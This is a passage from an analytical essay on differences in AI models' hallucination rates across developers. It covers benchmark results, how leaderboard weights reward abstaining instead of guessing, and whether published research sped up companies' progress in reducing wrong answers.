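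Every developer can read the same papers, but their models hallucinate at very different rates. Jackson and colleagues found in November 2025 that Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26% in their paper (their announcement gives both 26% and 28%). Grok 4 was at 64%, GPT-5 at 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88%.

These differences came from how readily the models guessed, not how much they knew. Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5, but it also answered fewer wrongly (22%, compared with 49%). By the formula above, knowing less should have raised Haiku's share of wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, while guessing less readily lowered it by about 40.

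For at least a year, some developers' models had left far more questions unanswered than others' had. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left about 35% of the questions unanswered and GPT-4o about 1%. If a lack of published methods had been the main thing holding developers back, the slower ones should have caught up as more research was published.

The gap between models' hallucination rates was wider in late 2026. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply a rate of about 69%. Across all questions, Fable gave at least five times as many wrong answers as Argon, but also many more right ones. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), from its yearly AI Index, reports rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models on a new test, but doesn't explain what the percentages are a share of.

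Rates also changed quickly within companies. OpenAI's fell with GPT-5.1, rose with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and fell again with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still had access to the research when it developed GPT-5.5, so a more likely explanation for the rise is that it made different choices about how readily each model should answer, or trained more on tasks that reward guessing.

The differences between companies' hallucination rates are good evidence that access to research isn't enough to produce a low rate. They don't rule out a benefit that all developers share, because the differences would be the same if published methods had lowered every company's rate by ten points. A developer that wants to reduce guessing may also depend on published methods, even if another developer reads about them and does nothing.

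### What customers and rankings reward

Customers care about false answers. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which 64% of respondents named inaccuracy as a concern, slightly more than named regulatory compliance or cybersecurity. Companies that sell models to businesses would have heard such complaints even without this research.

But customers also want answers, and a chatbot that often says "I don't know" may look worse than one that is confidently wrong, at least until someone checks the answers. Commercial pressure can therefore raise or lower hallucination rates. It didn't stop OpenAI from releasing o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than o1 on the company's PersonQA test, more than two years after ChatGPT had made hallucination a public problem.

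Rankings can make the benefit of caution easier to see. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that leading models had largely mastered with others, including AA-Omniscience. By June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index and "non-hallucination" (100% minus the hallucination rate) made up 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the weights in version 5.0 as 10% and 5%.

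These weights are small but can change which model ranks first. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If it had been 88%, like Gemini 3 Pro's, and everything else had stayed the same, Carbon would have scored nearly four points lower (5 × 0.77) and lost first place.

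Guessing less also costs a model some right answers, so the weights have to outweigh that loss. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong, and abstains on five. It then stops guessing on 20 questions where it had a 20% chance, which removes four right answers and 16 wrong ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 50, 45, 5 | 46, 29, 25 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 54% |
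| Points towards the index under version 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Points if accuracy had the full 15% weight | 7.5 | 6.9 |

The cautious version gains 1.4 points under the ranking's actual weights and would lose 0.6 if only accuracy counted. A company that wants to top this ranking therefore has a reason to reduce guessing. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lowest hallucination score could be "a significant selling point". It credits Carbon with that score because Carbon had the best net score, although Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

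Jackson and colleagues took their penalty from the SimpleQA paper and cited Kalai and colleagues on guessing, so an idea from published research entered a ranking on which companies compete. This is probably the clearest route by which research after 2022 could have changed what companies wanted from their models. But it is only one ranking, and 85% of its current weight goes to other tests.

### Work that companies didn't publish

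The drop in guessing by Google's models is among the clearest on record, but its cause is unknown. *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that Google disclosed few details about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google did mention reinforcement learning on problem-solving, multi-step reasoning and proofs. In the experiments on other models, such training tended to increase guessing, so Google probably did something else as well.

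Google seems more likely to have reduced guessing in Gemini 3.1 Pro by changing its training than by making the model write out several answers and compare them. The model used only about 2% more tokens than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' whole set of tests. Writing out several answers should have increased token use much more, unless the extra text wasn't counted. Published work on rewards for abstaining could have contributed to a change in training, but so could Google's own experiments.

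Companies also disclosed less about how they build their models during the period when hallucination rates fell furthest, which makes it harder to find out why the rates fell. The 2026 AI Index reports that AI companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. The undisclosed information includes details of training data and the effects of models after release.

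Unpublished work isn't wholly separate from published research, because the people who do it read papers and sometimes write them. Jason Wei moved from Google to OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 article on why models hallucinate lists among its contributors Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 study by Tian and colleagues on training models for factuality, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. People can bring methods into a company without leaving a citation, so the public record probably understates the influence of research, but nobody can tell by how much.

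### Would companies have got there anyway?

The best argument that the research mattered is that it produced public benchmarks. Developers often measure their models with published tests, their own or others', which give them a specific score to improve. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on LongFact, FActScore and SimpleQA. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate on its public FACTS tests fell by 55% on questions with search and 35% on closed-book questions. Without published tests, companies would still have tested their models privately, but customers and competitors would have found it harder to compare the results.

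Published failures save time too. A developer who has read that R-Tuning made a small model refuse most maths problems needn't spend weeks finding this out. Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training for too long on unfamiliar facts does harm can save time in the same way. These savings leave almost no public evidence, since companies seldom report the experiments they decided not to run.

However, the 2025 AI Index said that earlier benchmarks such as HaluEval and TruthfulQA "have failed to gain widespread adoption within the AI community". This is a little harsh on TruthfulQA, which OpenAI used to test WebGPT. The same report mentions SimpleQA, FACTS and Vectara's leaderboard as newer and more comprehensive tests. The 2026 edition still found that nearly all leading developers report results on capability tests, but few report much on responsible AI tests.

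OpenAI made a similar admission about methods when it wrote that better scoring could "broaden adoption of hallucination-reduction techniques", including ones from earlier research. If useful techniques were still underused in September 2025, the problem was more a lack of will to use them than a lack of techniques, so publishing more wouldn't have helped much.

The central idea, penalising wrong answers but not abstentions, was also easy to find. Exams had long used it, and the SimpleQA paper, *TruthRL* and Kalai and colleagues all took it up within about a year of each other. Removing any one of these papers would therefore have made little difference. Removing all three would have mattered more, but company researchers already had reinforcement learning, the exam precedent and Anthropic's 2022 work on whether models know what they know.

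Whether more researchers bring a solution sooner depends on what is missing. Suppose it is a method, and many groups search for it independently, each with the same small chance of finding it in any month. The average wait is then inversely proportional to the number of groups. If the groups active in 2022 would have needed 18 months on average, nine times as many would need two, so the method would arrive 16 months sooner.

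That is close to the most that growth in numbers could do under these assumptions. Groups that read the same papers try many of the same things, so their searches aren't independent. More people also can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for a stronger base model or for a company to decide that fewer wrong answers are worth slightly lower accuracy. If finding the method takes two months and the company then waits a year to use it, halving the search time brings the benefit forward by only one month out of 14.

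OpenAI's recovery after o3 suggests that deciding to act often took longer than working out what to do. Its own researchers had proposed a penalty for wrong answers before o3 came out, yet the large reduction in guessing came only with the small GPT-5 reasoning model, less than four months after o3. A company that can change so much in four months could probably have worked out a simple reward for abstaining on its own. Without the published research, the reduction in guessing would therefore more plausibly have come some months later, perhaps a year, than not at all.
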